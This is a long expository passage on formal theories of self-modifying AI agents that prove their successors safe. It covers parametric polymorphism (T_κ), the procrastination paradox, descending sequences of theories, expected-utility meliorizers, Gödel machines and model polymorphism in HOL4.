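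Suppose that the parent acts at time 20 on a proof in T_κ that its action keeps the level below 10 from time 20 to time 20+κ. By the soundness proof for T_κ, the theorem is true for every value of κ. Taking κ to be a million, the level is below 10 at time 1,000,020. The same argument works for every time after 20, so the tank never overflows. *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* similarly concludes that an agent's values in the doubling game survive any finite number of rewrites if the theory proves that they survive κ rewrites.

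One proof at time 20 is enough for this. The observer doesn't have to wait for or check the successors' proofs, although each successor still needs its own proof before it does anything other than the fallback.

In the tank example, the induction behind the soundness proof ends in a statement that is easy to check. If κ is 3 and no agent takes the fallback action, the parent's theorem relies on the successor's theorem being true when κ is 2. That theorem relies in turn on the next one being true when κ is 1. The last theorem has to be true only when κ is 0, and in that case it concerns only the level at time 23.

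The parent can't repeat the observer's reasoning, because it can't carry out the soundness proof within T_κ. Its actions are safe forever, but it can prove this only for the next κ steps, so it remains unsure about the successors after that.

### The agents do not count down

Although κ is described as "the number of steps that remain", it is the same number for every agent in the line, and each agent counts κ steps from its own present. If κ is 3, the agent at time 20 looks ahead to time 23, the agent at time 21 to time 24, and the agent at time 1,000 to time 1,003. κ therefore doesn't shrink from one agent to the next until it reaches 0 and some agent can't build a successor. The number falls only within a parent's reasoning about its successor's proofs. The parent at time 20, for example, treats its successor's theorem as if it were about κ−1 steps.

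The agents don't learn anything about κ by surviving. Keeping the tank safe for a million steps doesn't give a controller evidence that κ is at least a million, because the tank's history is the same whether κ is 0 or a billion. Adding that history to T_κ as an axiom rules out no value of κ, so the enlarged theory still doesn't prove that κ is positive or that it is below some limit. Like the first agent, the millionth can approve a successor like itself, but doesn't know what would follow from that successor's proofs if κ were 0. It can still act, because if κ is 0, its goal doesn't extend to anything the successor does.

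### What the argument takes for granted

The six-line approval is short partly because the setting is so convenient. It depends on several assumptions:

- The world follows known, deterministic rules, and each agent knows its present state exactly. If the pump sometimes delivered 6 units instead of 3, line 1 would fail for the parent at time 20, because the level might reach 11.
- The parent can read the successor's code and prove that it follows the criterion. The hardware also has to run that code as written. A successor that can skip the check, or whose proof checker has a bug, doesn't satisfy line 3.
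- A harmless fallback action is always available. Closing the valves works for a tank, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent.
- Safety breaks down into separate steps. The parent has to be able to deal with the present step by itself and leave the later ones to the successor.

The approval also doesn't guarantee that the successor will be useful. A successor that never finds a proof and closes the valves at once satisfies every condition in the argument.

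The demand for proof rules out risks that might be worth taking. One reader of *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* imagined a program that would almost certainly double the stakes but carries a tiny chance of self-destruction. An agent that demands a proof of safety refuses the program, which is wise if the offer is repeated indefinitely. But it would also refuse if the offer came only once, because its criterion provides no way to weigh a risk against a gain.

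Fallenstein designed the game to leave out such comparisons, so that every program is either safe or unsafe, and acknowledged what this might conceal. Fallenstein also wrote that the proof was tied to the game's rounds more closely than was desirable, and doubted whether its key idea would still work for an agent that maximises expected utility.

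## Which goals such an agent can pursue

Keeping a tank from overflowing suits T_κ because the goal amounts to one requirement for each time step. Finishing a repair before a certain date does not take that form, but T_κ can handle it if the designer words the goal carefully. If the goal is to press a button once, at any time, no wording leaves the controller free to choose when.

### What the two cases require of a goal

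The parent's argument for a successor has two cases, κ = 0 and κ > 0, and each limits the goals for which the argument works. Let G(t, κ) be the goal of the agent in control at time t. For the tank, G(t, κ) means that the level stays below 10 from t to t+κ.

If κ = 0, the parent can conclude nothing from its successor's proofs, so its own action at time t must establish G(t, 0). If κ > 0, the schema lets the parent infer G(t+1, κ−1) from the successor's proof of G(t+1, κ). That result and the parent's action at time t must together imply G(t, κ). The fallback action must also achieve the goal from any state the parent might leave the world in, because the successor may find no proof.

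The tank meets all three conditions. A goal that concerns the whole future at once fails the first condition, because nothing the parent does at time t determines whether it is achieved. For some goals, this failure prevents a serious mistake, even though it looks like a defect of T_κ.

### The button argument

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is that someone presses a certain button, at whatever time. At each step the agent either presses it or does nothing. If it does nothing, it faces exactly the same situation at the next step with the same code. Its fallback action is to press. Suppose that the agent fully trusts its own later proofs. It can then reason as follows about doing nothing:

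1. At the next step, the agent will either press the button or do nothing again.
2. If it does nothing again, it will have found a proof that someone presses the button later.
3. Whatever it proves is true, so in that case someone does press the button later.
4. Either way there will be a press, so doing nothing now achieves the goal.

The agent therefore does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way and also does nothing, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Each version's conclusion depends on the next version's, and the chain has no last member.

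Line 3 uses the soundness schema for the agent's own theory, which makes that theory inconsistent, but the same bad decision also occurs with consistent theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an infinite sequence of consistent theories, known as Marcello's waterfall, in which each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. The sequence avoids the contradiction that arises in the simpler sequence because the soundness schema in each theory depends on a condition that PA can prove for each particular place in the sequence but not for all places at once.

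In a 2013 note, Yudkowsky presented a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that if each theory in such a sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, the theories have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms of PA but contains extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on).

The button example shows why. Suppose agent i uses theory i and does nothing exactly when theory i proves that some later agent presses the button. Theory i can prove that either agent i+1 presses or theory i+1 proves that a later agent does. Since theory i trusts theory i+1, it can prove from either case that some agent after agent i presses, so agent i does nothing. The same is true of every agent, so nobody presses and every theory in the sequence has proved a falsehood. "Some later agent presses" can be true only in a model with extra numbers, where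 the press comes after every time that anyone will reach.

*Vingean Reflection*, a survey of open problems in this field, also attributes the failure of Marcello's waterfall to its trust in itself, and lists parametric polymorphism among the designs that avoid this failure. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues is subject to almost the same form of the paradox.

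An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids this problem because it can't take the step in line 3. It finds no proof that doing nothing is acceptable, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and that a remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Three ways to write the goal in T_κ

An agent that uses T_κ trusts its successor only if κ > 0, so whether it presses the button depends on what its goal requires when κ = 0. Suppose that the button is unpressed at time 0 and that the agent waits if it can prove that waiting achieves its goal; otherwise it presses the button.

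| Goal of the agent at time t | Waiting if κ = 0 | Waiting if κ > 0 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A press between t and t+κ | fails | succeeds | presses at time 0 |
| A press by time 5 | not provable | succeeds, if t < 5 | presses at time 0 |
| If 5 ≤ t+κ, a press by time 5 | succeeds, if t < 5 | succeeds, if t < 5 | may wait until time 5, then presses |

The first version copies the wording of the tank's goal. If κ = 0, the period from t to t+κ contains only time t, so an agent that waits at time t misses it. Every theorem of T_κ is true when κ is 0, so T_κ does not prove that waiting achieves the goal, and the agent presses at once. This rules out procrastination, but also any delay, even when a later press would be better.

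The second version has a fixed deadline and doesn't mention κ. If κ > 0, the parent can easily justify waiting at time 0. The successor will either press at time 1 or have a proof that there will be a press by time 5, and the schema lets the parent draw the same conclusion from that proof. If κ = 0, the parent knows only that the successor has a proof. It can't rule out that T_κ is inconsistent and that every later agent will find a worthless proof in favour of waiting. To prove that waiting works, the parent would have to prove that T_κ is consistent, which T_κ can prove only on the condition that κ > 0. The parent therefore presses at time 0, five steps earlier than it has to. It could still hand over to a simple timer that presses at time 5, since it can work out what a timer does without trusting any proofs.

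The third version makes the deadline count only if it lies within the next κ steps. Consider an agent that waits at time 3:

- If κ is 0 or 1, then t+κ is at most 4. The deadline is out of range and the goal is satisfied whatever happens.
- If κ is 2 or more, there has to be a press by time 5. The successor may press at time 4, which is early enough. Otherwise it has a proof of "if 5 ≤ 4+κ, there is a press by time 5". The schema turns this into "if 5 ≤ 3+κ, there is a press by time 5", which is exactly the parent's goal.

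As with the tank, one proof covers every value of κ, and it works the same way at times 0 to 4. At time 5 the condition becomes 5 ≤ 5+κ, which is true for every κ. Waiting would miss the deadline, so the agent finds no proof in favour of waiting and presses by default.

An outside observer can again be sure of more than the agent can prove. The theorem that justifies waiting at time 0 is "if 5 ≤ κ, there is a press by time 5". This theorem is true when κ is 5, so there is a press by time 5.

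The third version also works for jobs that take longer than one step. Suppose a repair takes three steps and has to be finished by time 5, and the fallback is to begin the repair and complete it. At time 2 the agent can still wait, since a successor that begins at time 3 finishes at time 5. Waiting at time 3 would make the repair late, which breaks the goal only if κ is at least 2. But one such value is enough to prevent a proof, so the agent begins at time 3.

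### Goals whose failure shows at a definite time

The third version of the button goal has the same structure as the tank's goal. The tank's goal fails when the level first reaches 10. The button goal fails at time 5 if nobody has pressed the button by then, and it cannot fail earlier. In both cases the agent's goal is that no failure occurs between now and κ steps from now. A designer can treat any goal this way if every failure shows at some definite time. Such goals include keeping a temperature within limits, finishing a job by a fixed date, and servicing a pump at least once in every ten steps.

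The goal "press the button at some time" is different because its failure never shows at any definite time. However long the button has stayed unpressed, somebody might still press it at the next step. If the designer asks that no failure shows within κ steps, the agent satisfies the goal trivially and can wait forever. If the designer asks for a press within κ steps, the agent has to press immediately. Neither wording lets the agent choose a good moment while guaranteeing that the button eventually gets pressed.

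A distant deadline is the obvious compromise and may be good enough for most practical purposes, but it gives the agent no reason to act before the last permitted moment. If the deadline is time 1,000,000, pressing at that time satisfies the goal just as well as pressing at time 10.

The restriction on goals also arises without κ. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a different construction, developed with Christiano, that admits much the same goals. It uses a sequence of theories S_0, S_1, S_2 and so on, where S_n consists of PA and the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then S_(n+1) is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, no n codes such a proof, and PA can prove this for each particular n by direct computation, so S_n proves that S_(n+1) is consistent. The theories S_n are also sound if ZFC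 is consistent, unlike the theories in Marcello's waterfall.

Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough to ensure that any Π1 statement S_(n+1) proves is true. A Π1 statement claims that some property checkable by computation holds of every natural number. "The tank never overflows" is one, if a computer can work out the tank's level at any given time. Suppose S_(n+1) proves this statement and it is false. Then the tank overflows at some particular time, and PA can prove this, because the level up to that time can be computed. S_(n+1) would therefore prove both the statement and its negation, which a consistent theory can't do.

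The argument doesn't work for "there is a press at some time". If that statement is false, no finite computation shows that it is false, so a consistent theory could still prove it. An agent that uses S_n can therefore trust a successor that uses S_(n+1) to protect the tank, but not to press the button eventually. Unlike an agent that uses T_κ, it can prove permanent safety rather than safety for κ steps, but its successor has to use a different theory.

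### An oracle instead of a time limit

In 2014 the LessWrong contributor Squark proposed a way to remove κ's time limit from the goal. Squark wanted agents that could estimate how well they would do. An agent can't prove any useful estimate if only the next κ steps count and nothing is known about κ. In Squark's variant, κ no longer measures time, and each agent can consult an oracle, a device outside the theory that answers yes to every question of the form "is κ greater than n?"

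An agent may act on a proof in T_κ of "if κ > n, this action achieves the goal", as long as the oracle has confirmed that κ > n. The successor's criterion is the same except that κ+1 replaces κ throughout the theorem it has to prove. Apart from the fallback, which needs its own argument as before, the parent can approve the successor as follows:

1. Suppose that κ > 0. The successor acts on a proof of "if κ+1 > n, this action achieves the goal", for some n such that the oracle has confirmed κ > n.
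2. The shifted soundness schema gives "if κ > n, this action achieves the goal".
3. Since κ > n, the action does achieve the goal.

T_κ proves that if κ > 0, building the successor achieves the goal, and the oracle confirms that κ > 0. This argument does not require the goal to have a time limit or to divide into steps. Squark's example is the goal that the agent at step m must output m².

In the discussion, Soares first read the criterion as one that an agent could satisfy trivially, by choosing n so large that "κ > n" is false. Squark answered that the agent may use only values of n that the oracle has confirmed. Soares then asked what the oracle amounts to in logical terms. If it is an axiom that κ exceeds every number, the theory is inconsistent. If it is a formula that the agent can prove for each n separately but not for all n at once, Squark has reinvented Marcello's waterfall. Squark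 replied that the oracle is neither, because the agent is a program that consults it and never proves its answers. This seems to meet the objection as long as the successor runs on the same hardware with the same oracle. Squark acknowledged that approving a successor with a newly built oracle is harder and not fully solved.

Soares's last objection was that, without a time limit in the goal, the agent would probably be vulnerable to the button argument. Squark agreed that it is. T_κ treats κ as an ordinary finite number, so the agents can prove that the oracle will eventually answer no. The agent at step m can justify waiting only if κ > m. If κ were 12, the oracle would answer no at step 12, and the agent at that step would press the button. T_κ can therefore prove that some agent will press it, whatever κ is. But the real oracle never answers no, so every agent waits.

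Squark's remedy is to allow only goals whose failure is certain after finitely many steps, whatever happens later. One example is the goal of outputting m²+1 at every step m, or else outputting the fallback, 0, at the first step that departs from this pattern. Any violation can be detected at the first departure. Up to that step, the agents have asked the oracle only finitely many questions, and a large enough ordinary number κ would have produced the same answers. Since the theorems of T_κ are true for that κ, the violation can't happen. The argument fails for the button because no ordinary number matches the oracle's answers forever.

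For agents that measure degrees of success, Squark's corresponding condition is that the measure be semicontinuous, which roughly means that a history's value must not drop suddenly in the limit. The button goal violates this condition. A history in which the agent presses the button is a complete success no matter how late the press comes, but as the press is delayed further and further, these histories converge to one in which the agent never presses it, which is a complete failure.

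This restriction, which Squark considered mild, is close to the one the original T_κ already imposes, so the oracle mainly makes goals easier to write down and lets an agent prove that it achieves them in full. It does little to widen the range of goals that an agent can safely pursue.

### Ordinals and deadlines chosen later

Squark's agents are mistaken about their own future, since they can prove that the oracle will eventually stop the line. Squark tried to correct this by letting κ stand for an ordinal instead of a natural number. An agent whose oracle confirmed that κ is at least ω, the first infinite ordinal, would know that the line never ends. If κ were at least ω+1, the agent would also know that its successor would know this, and if κ were at least ω+ω, the agent would know that all later agents would know it too.

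Soares objected that every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the line could be arbitrarily long but not infinite. Squark replied that the agents don't descend through the ordinals, because each successor's question to the oracle shifts to compensate. Squark later found the real fault and retracted the construction. The successor's theorem concerns κ+1, but the parent needs the same statement about κ. The ordinal version of the schema lets the parent replace κ with any smaller ordinal. To get the statement about κ, it has to choose the ordinal immediately before κ, which is 6 if κ is 7. But ω has no immediate predecessor. Replacing κ with 0, 1, 2 and so on gives statements about every positive finite number, but never about ω. The agent can't rule out that κ also lacks an immediate predecessor, so the approval fails. The theory may still be sound, but an agent can't use it in this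 way to trust its successor.

In the same discussion, Soares mentioned that Fallenstein had a stronger form of parametric polymorphism that does use ordinals. It can express goals such as eventually doing something, where the agent has a while before it must choose a deadline. Soares pointed to his own report *Fallenstein's Monster* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, technical report 2013–7) for an unpolished version of the technique.

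An agent could use a descending sequence of ordinals to postpone its choice of deadline without postponing it for ever. The sequence works as a counter that must go down at every step until someone presses the button. A counter that starts at 5 sets a deadline from the beginning. One that starts at ω drops at the first step to any finite number the agent chooses, such as 40 or 4,000,000. One that starts at ω+3 goes through ω+2, ω+1 and ω first, so the agent has three steps to learn more before it commits. If the counter starts at ω+ω, the agent can first choose how long to put off choosing the deadline. In every case the counter reaches 0 after finitely many steps. Soares added that some goals remain hard to express even in the stronger version, for reasons closely related to the procrastination paradox.

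## Fallenstein and Soares on agents that compare expected utilities

In the tank and button examples, an agent either achieves its goal or misses it, but many decisions are matters of degree. Two ways of running a reservoir may both keep the water below the top of the wall, but one may waste less water. In their 2014 conference paper, Fallenstein and Soares handle such decisions by giving every outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

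Fallenstein and Soares work out what the parent's theory must prove about the successor's theory when utilities replace goals. They don't use κ, but one can check whether any particular theory, including T_κ, meets this requirement.

Fallenstein and Soares take their setting from Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), which treats an agent as part of its environment. The environment runs the agent's program, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. In older models, such as Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI, the agent is outside the world and assumes that its later versions will keep maximising expected utility. An agent inside the world has to establish that they will. Fallenstein and Soares reduce the problem to a single decision, in which the agent makes one observation and picks one action from a finite list. The action includes the state in which the agent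 leaves its own program.

### An untrusted proposer and a checker

The agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation, and a component called the suggester, which looks for something better. After an observation, the suggester returns either an error or an action together with a formal proof of the target theorem:

The expected utility of the proposed action is at least that of the fallback action.

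A checker goes through the proof line by line. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback action.

The suggester can be a vast program that no one understands or trusts, because a bad suggestion has no effect without a valid proof. As long as the theorems of the agent's theory are true, the agent's expected utility is never lower than that of its fallback. Fallenstein and Soares connect this with Ben Goertzel's phrase "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A fallback of doing nothing is unlikely to destroy anything, and the designers choose a suggester that they hope will find something beneficial.

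The agent also doesn't need to calculate any expected utilities. It has a definition of them in the language of set theory, and a proof can show that one number is at least as large as another without finding the value of either.

An agent like this accepts any action that it can prove is no worse than the fallback, even if a much better action exists. A comment under Squark's post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* calls it a "meliorizer", as opposed to a maximizer, which finds the best strategy. Demski and colleagues have since sketched tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, but those agents reason with probabilities instead of proofs.

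### What the parent has to prove about a rewrite

Suppose that a reservoir's controller considers installing a successor with the same architecture. The successor has its own suggester, fallback policy and theory. The parent's suggester has to prove that the rewrite is worth at least as much as the parent's fallback action. Fallenstein and Soares's argument uses four conditions:

1. The rewrite is worth the average of what the successor's actions will be worth after each possible observation, weighted by probability. The average also includes the possibility of a breakdown, in which the successor never gets to observe and act as its program prescribes.
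2. If the successor were to take its own fallback action after every observation, the rewrite would still be worth at least as much as the parent's fallback action.
3. After every observation, the successor's actual action is worth at least as much as its fallback action.
4. Whatever the successor's theory proves is true. In other words, the parent's theory proves the soundness schema for the successor's theory.

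For example, suppose the parent's fallback is worth 0.6. The next day will be dry with probability 0.5 and wet with probability 0.4, and with probability 0.1 lightning will destroy the successor's computer. The successor's fallback is worth 0.8 on a dry day and 0.5 on a wet one, and the outcome after a lightning strike is worth 0.2. If the successor only used its fallback, the rewrite would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.62, which satisfies condition 2. By condition 3, the successor's actual actions are worth at least 0.8 on a dry day and at least 0.5 on a wet one. By condition 1, the rewrite is therefore worth at least 0.62, and the target theorem follows.

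The parent doesn't know what the successor will do on a wet day. If the successor finds an action worth 0.7, the rewrite is really worth 0.70, but the parent doesn't need to know this.

Conditions 1 and 2 concern the reservoir, the weather and the machinery. Whether they hold depends on the case, and the designers can often ensure that they do. For instance, if installing the successor loses no utility and both agents' fallback is to do nothing, installing it and then doing nothing is worth as much as doing nothing without installing it.

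The parent derives condition 3 from the successor's code and condition 4. Given its code, the successor takes either its fallback action, which is as good as itself, or an action for which there is a proof of the target theorem. By condition 4, that theorem is true.

Condition 4 is therefore the only one about logic. It doesn't involve the reservoir or utilities, and improving the sensors or the weather forecast doesn't help satisfy it. If both agents use ZFC, Löb's theorem rules it out, so the parent can't justify the rewrite in this way even if conditions 1 and 2 are certain.

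The argument needs only a small part of condition 4, namely the soundness schema for statements that a certain action is worth at least as much as the fallback. The parent's theory can therefore be useful even if it lets the parent trust the successor's theory only for inequalities of this kind.

### Harmless rewrites without endless delay

A solution must let the parent make harmless rewrites without leading back to the button argument. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, since ZFC never permits endless delay and a theory with its own soundness schema permits every rewrite.

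Fallenstein and Soares restate the button problem with utilities. Pressing the button has utility 1 and is also the fallback. Waiting leaves the agent in the same situation, so they define its value as the value of whatever the agent does next. As before, an agent that trusts its own theory waits every time. The definition then only sets the value of waiting equal to itself, which is true of any number, including 0.

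The agents can't delay forever if all the theories in the line are sound. An agent that waits has a proof that waiting is as good as pressing the button, and a sound theory proves this only if it is true. The chain that descends from ZFC plus seven soundness schemas therefore avoids endless delay, but it permits only seven rewrites. Marcello's waterfall permits any number, but its theories are unsound and its agents never press the button.

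Fallenstein and Soares find another partial solution more promising, the sequence of theories S_0, S_1, S_2, ... from Fallenstein's 2013 note. These theories are sound if ZFC is consistent, and each one proves that the next is sound for Π1 statements. An agent that uses S_n can therefore build a successor that uses S_{n+1}, and the line of successors never has to end.

The successors get slightly weaker. S_n proves everything S_(n+1) proves, because the only axiom S_(n+1) adds to PA is a Π1 statement, and S_n proves that the Π1 theorems of S_(n+1) are true. S_n also proves that S_(n+1) is consistent, which S_(n+1) can't prove about itself. So each rewrite loses at least one theorem, but the total loss is small. The proof-theoretic ordinal, which logicians use to measure a theory's strength, can't rise along this sequence. Ordinals can't keep falling forever, so it eventually stays the same.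 Fallenstein conjectured that it equals the ordinal of PA from the start.

This trust can be extended only slightly to more complicated statements. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from a known result about 2-consistency, which is stronger than consistency and also excludes certain false theorems. The result is that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. A designer would need such a program to tell each agent which theory its successor should use.

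### Turning a discounted sum into a Π1 statement

The agent can use S_n only if its target theorem is a Π1 statement. Fallenstein and Soares therefore replace the single expected utility with a series of expected utilities, one for each future time step, and multiply each by a discount. The discounts sum to a finite number, so the far future counts for less and less.

Suppose the discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. If the proposed action yields a utility of 0.8 at every step and the fallback yields 0.6, their discounted totals are 0.8 and 0.6, so the action is better. But each total is an infinite sum, and in general no computation can add up infinitely many terms.

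The solution is to add up the discounted utilities for a fixed number of steps and bound the rest. The utility at each later step is between 0 and 1, so the later steps together add between 0 and the sum of the remaining discounts. After two steps, the action's discounted utilities add up to 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.6 and the remaining discounts add up to 0.25, so its total is at most 0.85. The fallback's discounted utilities add up to 0.45 over the same two steps, so its total is at least 0.45.

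| Steps counted | Highest possible total for the action | Lowest possible total for the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.825 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | 0.5625 |

The figures for the action fall towards 0.8, and those for the fallback rise towards 0.6. The target theorem is equivalent to this statement:

For all numbers N and M, the highest possible total for the action after N steps is at least the lowest possible total for the fallback after M steps.

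If the action's true total is at least the fallback's, every such comparison holds, because the first figure is never below the action's true total and the second is never above the fallback's. If the action's true total is smaller, the two figures eventually get close enough to the true totals that some comparison fails. A computer can check each comparison, so the claim that they all hold is a Π1 statement.

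Suppose the utilities are swapped, so that the action yields 0.6 at every step and the fallback 0.8. After three steps the action has earned 0.525 and can gain at most another 0.125, for a total of 0.65. The fallback has already earned 0.7, so three steps are enough to refute the claim that the action is at least as good. An agent that uses S_n can therefore trust its successor's proof of the target theorem, just as it can trust a proof that the tank never overflows.

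The words "at least" matter because "the action is strictly better than the fallback" is not generally a Π1 statement. When the two are exactly equal, the statement is false, but no finite number of steps shows this. Requiring a definite margin avoids the problem, since "the action is better by at least 0.01" is a Π1 statement.

Discounting also changes the button problem. Suppose the agent gets utility 0 at each step before it presses the button and 1 at each step from then on. Pressing immediately is worth 1, pressing one step later is worth 1/2, and never pressing is worth 0. Waiting is now worse than pressing immediately, so a sound theory can't prove that waiting is as good.

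This method requires the utilities, the discounts and the discounts' total to be rational numbers that a program can compute, whereas the original agent needed only a definition of its expected utility. With the discounts 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all the steps after the tenth together count for less than a thousandth of the total. A designer can choose discounts that shrink more slowly, but their sum must still be finite. Fallenstein and Soares state that an argument like the one with four conditions works for S_n, but leave out the details for lack of space.

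Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes a more drastic restriction, to finite models. The observable universe can hold only about 10^120 bits of information, so models of agents can be finite, and Hibbard considers it unnecessary to face the difficulties that infinite sets create for such agents. In a finite world with a finite number of time steps, agents wouldn't need to trust each other's proofs if they could compute for long enough to settle every target theorem. But a world with n bits of memory can have 2^n states, more than any parent has time to go through, so agents still need trust in practice.

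### The same comparison in T_κ

T_κ can also handle discounted utilities if κ replaces N as the point where the counting stops. The agent's target theorem becomes:

If we count the action's utilities over the next κ steps as they are, and every later utility as 1, the action's total is at least the fallback's full total.

Suppose that the parent's fallback has a total of 0.6. The rewrite yields 0.7 at the present step, and the successor's fallback would yield 0.6 at every step after that. With the same discounts as before, the parent can prove the target theorem as follows:

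1. If κ = 0, only the present step counts. It contributes 0.35, and all later steps contribute 0.5. The total is 0.85, which is more than 0.6.
2. If κ > 0, the successor takes either its fallback action or an action for which T_κ proves the target theorem. In the second case, the shifted soundness schema gives the theorem with κ−1 in place of κ. Either way, the successor's action has a total of at least 0.6 when κ−1 further steps count and every later utility is 1.
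3. The successor starts one step later, so its total counts for half as much from the parent's point of view. The rewrite is therefore worth at least 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65, which is again more than 0.6.

Conditions 1 and 2 are the same as before, and the shifted schema serves the same purpose as condition 4. Since every theorem of T_κ is true at every value of κ, an outside observer can let κ grow until the allowance for later steps is negligible, and conclude that the rewrite is worth at least 0.6. In 2012, Fallenstein doubted that the idea behind T_κ would work for an agent that maximises expected utility, but it does work for one that only tries to improve on its fallback and discounts the future.

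| | Agents that use S_n | Agents that use T_κ |
|---|---|---|
| Successor's theory | S_(n+1), which is slightly weaker | T_κ again |
| Statements the parent can trust | Π1 statements, exactly as the successor proves them | any statement, but only if κ > 0 and with κ−1 in place of κ |
| What the parent can prove about a rewrite | that it is at least as good as the fallback over the whole future | the same, but with every utility more than κ steps away counted as 1 |
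| What the designer has to believe | PA is sound and ZFC is consistent | PA is sound |

The designer can easily drop the extra assumption for S_n by using a variant, mentioned in Fallenstein's note, whose axioms refer to proofs of a contradiction in S_0 instead of in ZFC. The variant's theories are consistent if PA is consistent, if PA with the axiom that PA is consistent is also consistent, and so on. Anyone who believes that PA is sound already accepts these conditions.

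S_n is the better choice if the world is computable and the parent itself has to be sure about the whole future. The main advantage of T_κ is that no successor loses a theorem. T_κ also works with uncomputable utilities, as long as they can be defined in the language of arithmetic.

### Why the argument fails for the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares's agent resembles the one Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. The machine starts by running an ordinary problem-solving routine alongside a search for proofs. It switches to a new program once it has proved that switching now has a higher utility than keeping its present code.

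If the machine leaves its code as it is, the search continues, so switching to a new program has to be better than waiting for anything the search might find later. Schmidhuber infers that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in this sense, assuming that its axioms are consistent.

In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, a Gödel machine is an agent whose fallback is to remain itself. If it considers a successor that uses the same theory, it runs into the usual Löbian obstacle. But its fallback creates another difficulty, even when the proposed program is simple and doesn't rely on proofs.

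Suppose the machine's present routine earns 0.5 and a simple replacement would certainly earn 0.9. To justify the switch, the machine has to prove that leaving its code alone is worth less than 0.9. But if its axioms were inconsistent, its search could produce a proof in favour of any program, including one that earns 1. The machine can't prove that its axioms are consistent, so it can't rule this out and can't prove that the replacement is better.

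Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem, in which switching only has to be at least as good as not switching. This doesn't help in the example, because 0.9 is still less than 1. A proof of consistency wouldn't be enough either, since the machine would still need an upper limit on what a sound search might find.

The difficulty doesn't block every rewrite. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its current routine begins with a long phase that earns nothing. Pressing the lever immediately is provably better, because no later discovery can recover the reward lost in the meantime. The proof works because the new behaviour is already the best possible, so even an inconsistent search couldn't find anything better.

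Another of Schmidhuber's examples looks more doubtful. He suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof search is worth the short time the change takes. But a faster search is an improvement only if the programs it finds are good. If the axioms were inconsistent, the first program it found might be harmful, and the machine would switch to it sooner.

Schmidhuber knew that Gödel's theorem limits what the machine can prove, but argued that this shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. That argument seems too quick, because people who believe that the axioms are sound can approve rewrites that the machine has to refuse. Schmidhuber's own optimality theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove. Fallenstein and Soares's agent doesn't have to compare a rewrite with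 its own future searches, because its fallback can be as simple as leaving the sluices closed, and the parent can work out the value of doing that.

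## Model polymorphism and its implementation in a theorem prover

An agent that uses T_κ can trust its successor because the designer gave it special axioms about proofs. Model polymorphism replaces these axioms with a theorem provable in an ordinary theory, provided that certain very large sets exist. Fallenstein and Soares described the technique in *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, a 2015 technical report reviewing work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. In the abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New report*, they concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but consider proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

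Later that year, Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* implemented the technique in the theorem prover HOL4. Ramana Kumar was then a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge. HOL is short for higher-order logic, a theory in which every object has a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers". HOL is much stronger than PA. For example, it proves outright that the player always wins the hydra game.

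### From provable to true by way of a model

A model of a theory is a collection of objects in which all the theory's axioms are true. The natural numbers are a model of PA, for example. Rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem of a theory is true in every model of it. This gives a way to get from "HOL proves φ" to φ:

1. HOL proves φ.
2. So φ is true in every model of HOL.
3. M is a model of HOL in which φ means the same as it does outside.
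4. So φ is true.

Kumar and other colleagues had already proved the step from line 1 to line 2 inside HOL4. Line 3 is harder because HOL can't prove that it has a model M. A contradiction isn't true in any model, so such a proof would also prove HOL's own consistency. The existence of M therefore has to be an extra assumption.

The meaning of φ matters because a model can contain unintended objects, such as the extra numbers in the button example. M has to have the same numbers as the world outside.

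Fallenstein and Kumar get M by assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. A cardinal is the size of a set, and it is strongly inaccessible if it meets three conditions:

- It is larger than the set of natural numbers.
- A set of this size is never the union of a smaller number of smaller sets.
- If a set is smaller than this, then so is the set of all its subsets.

The set of natural numbers meets the last two conditions. Finitely many finite sets have a finite union, and a finite set has finitely many subsets, so neither operation produces an infinite set from finite ones. Likewise, neither operation reaches a strongly inaccessible cardinal from sets below it. These sets therefore form a universe in which all the axioms of set theory are true. Every type in HOL can be interpreted as one of these sets, so the universe is also a model of HOL. Standard set theory, if consistent,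 doesn't prove that such a cardinal exists.

### One cardinal is enough for one step

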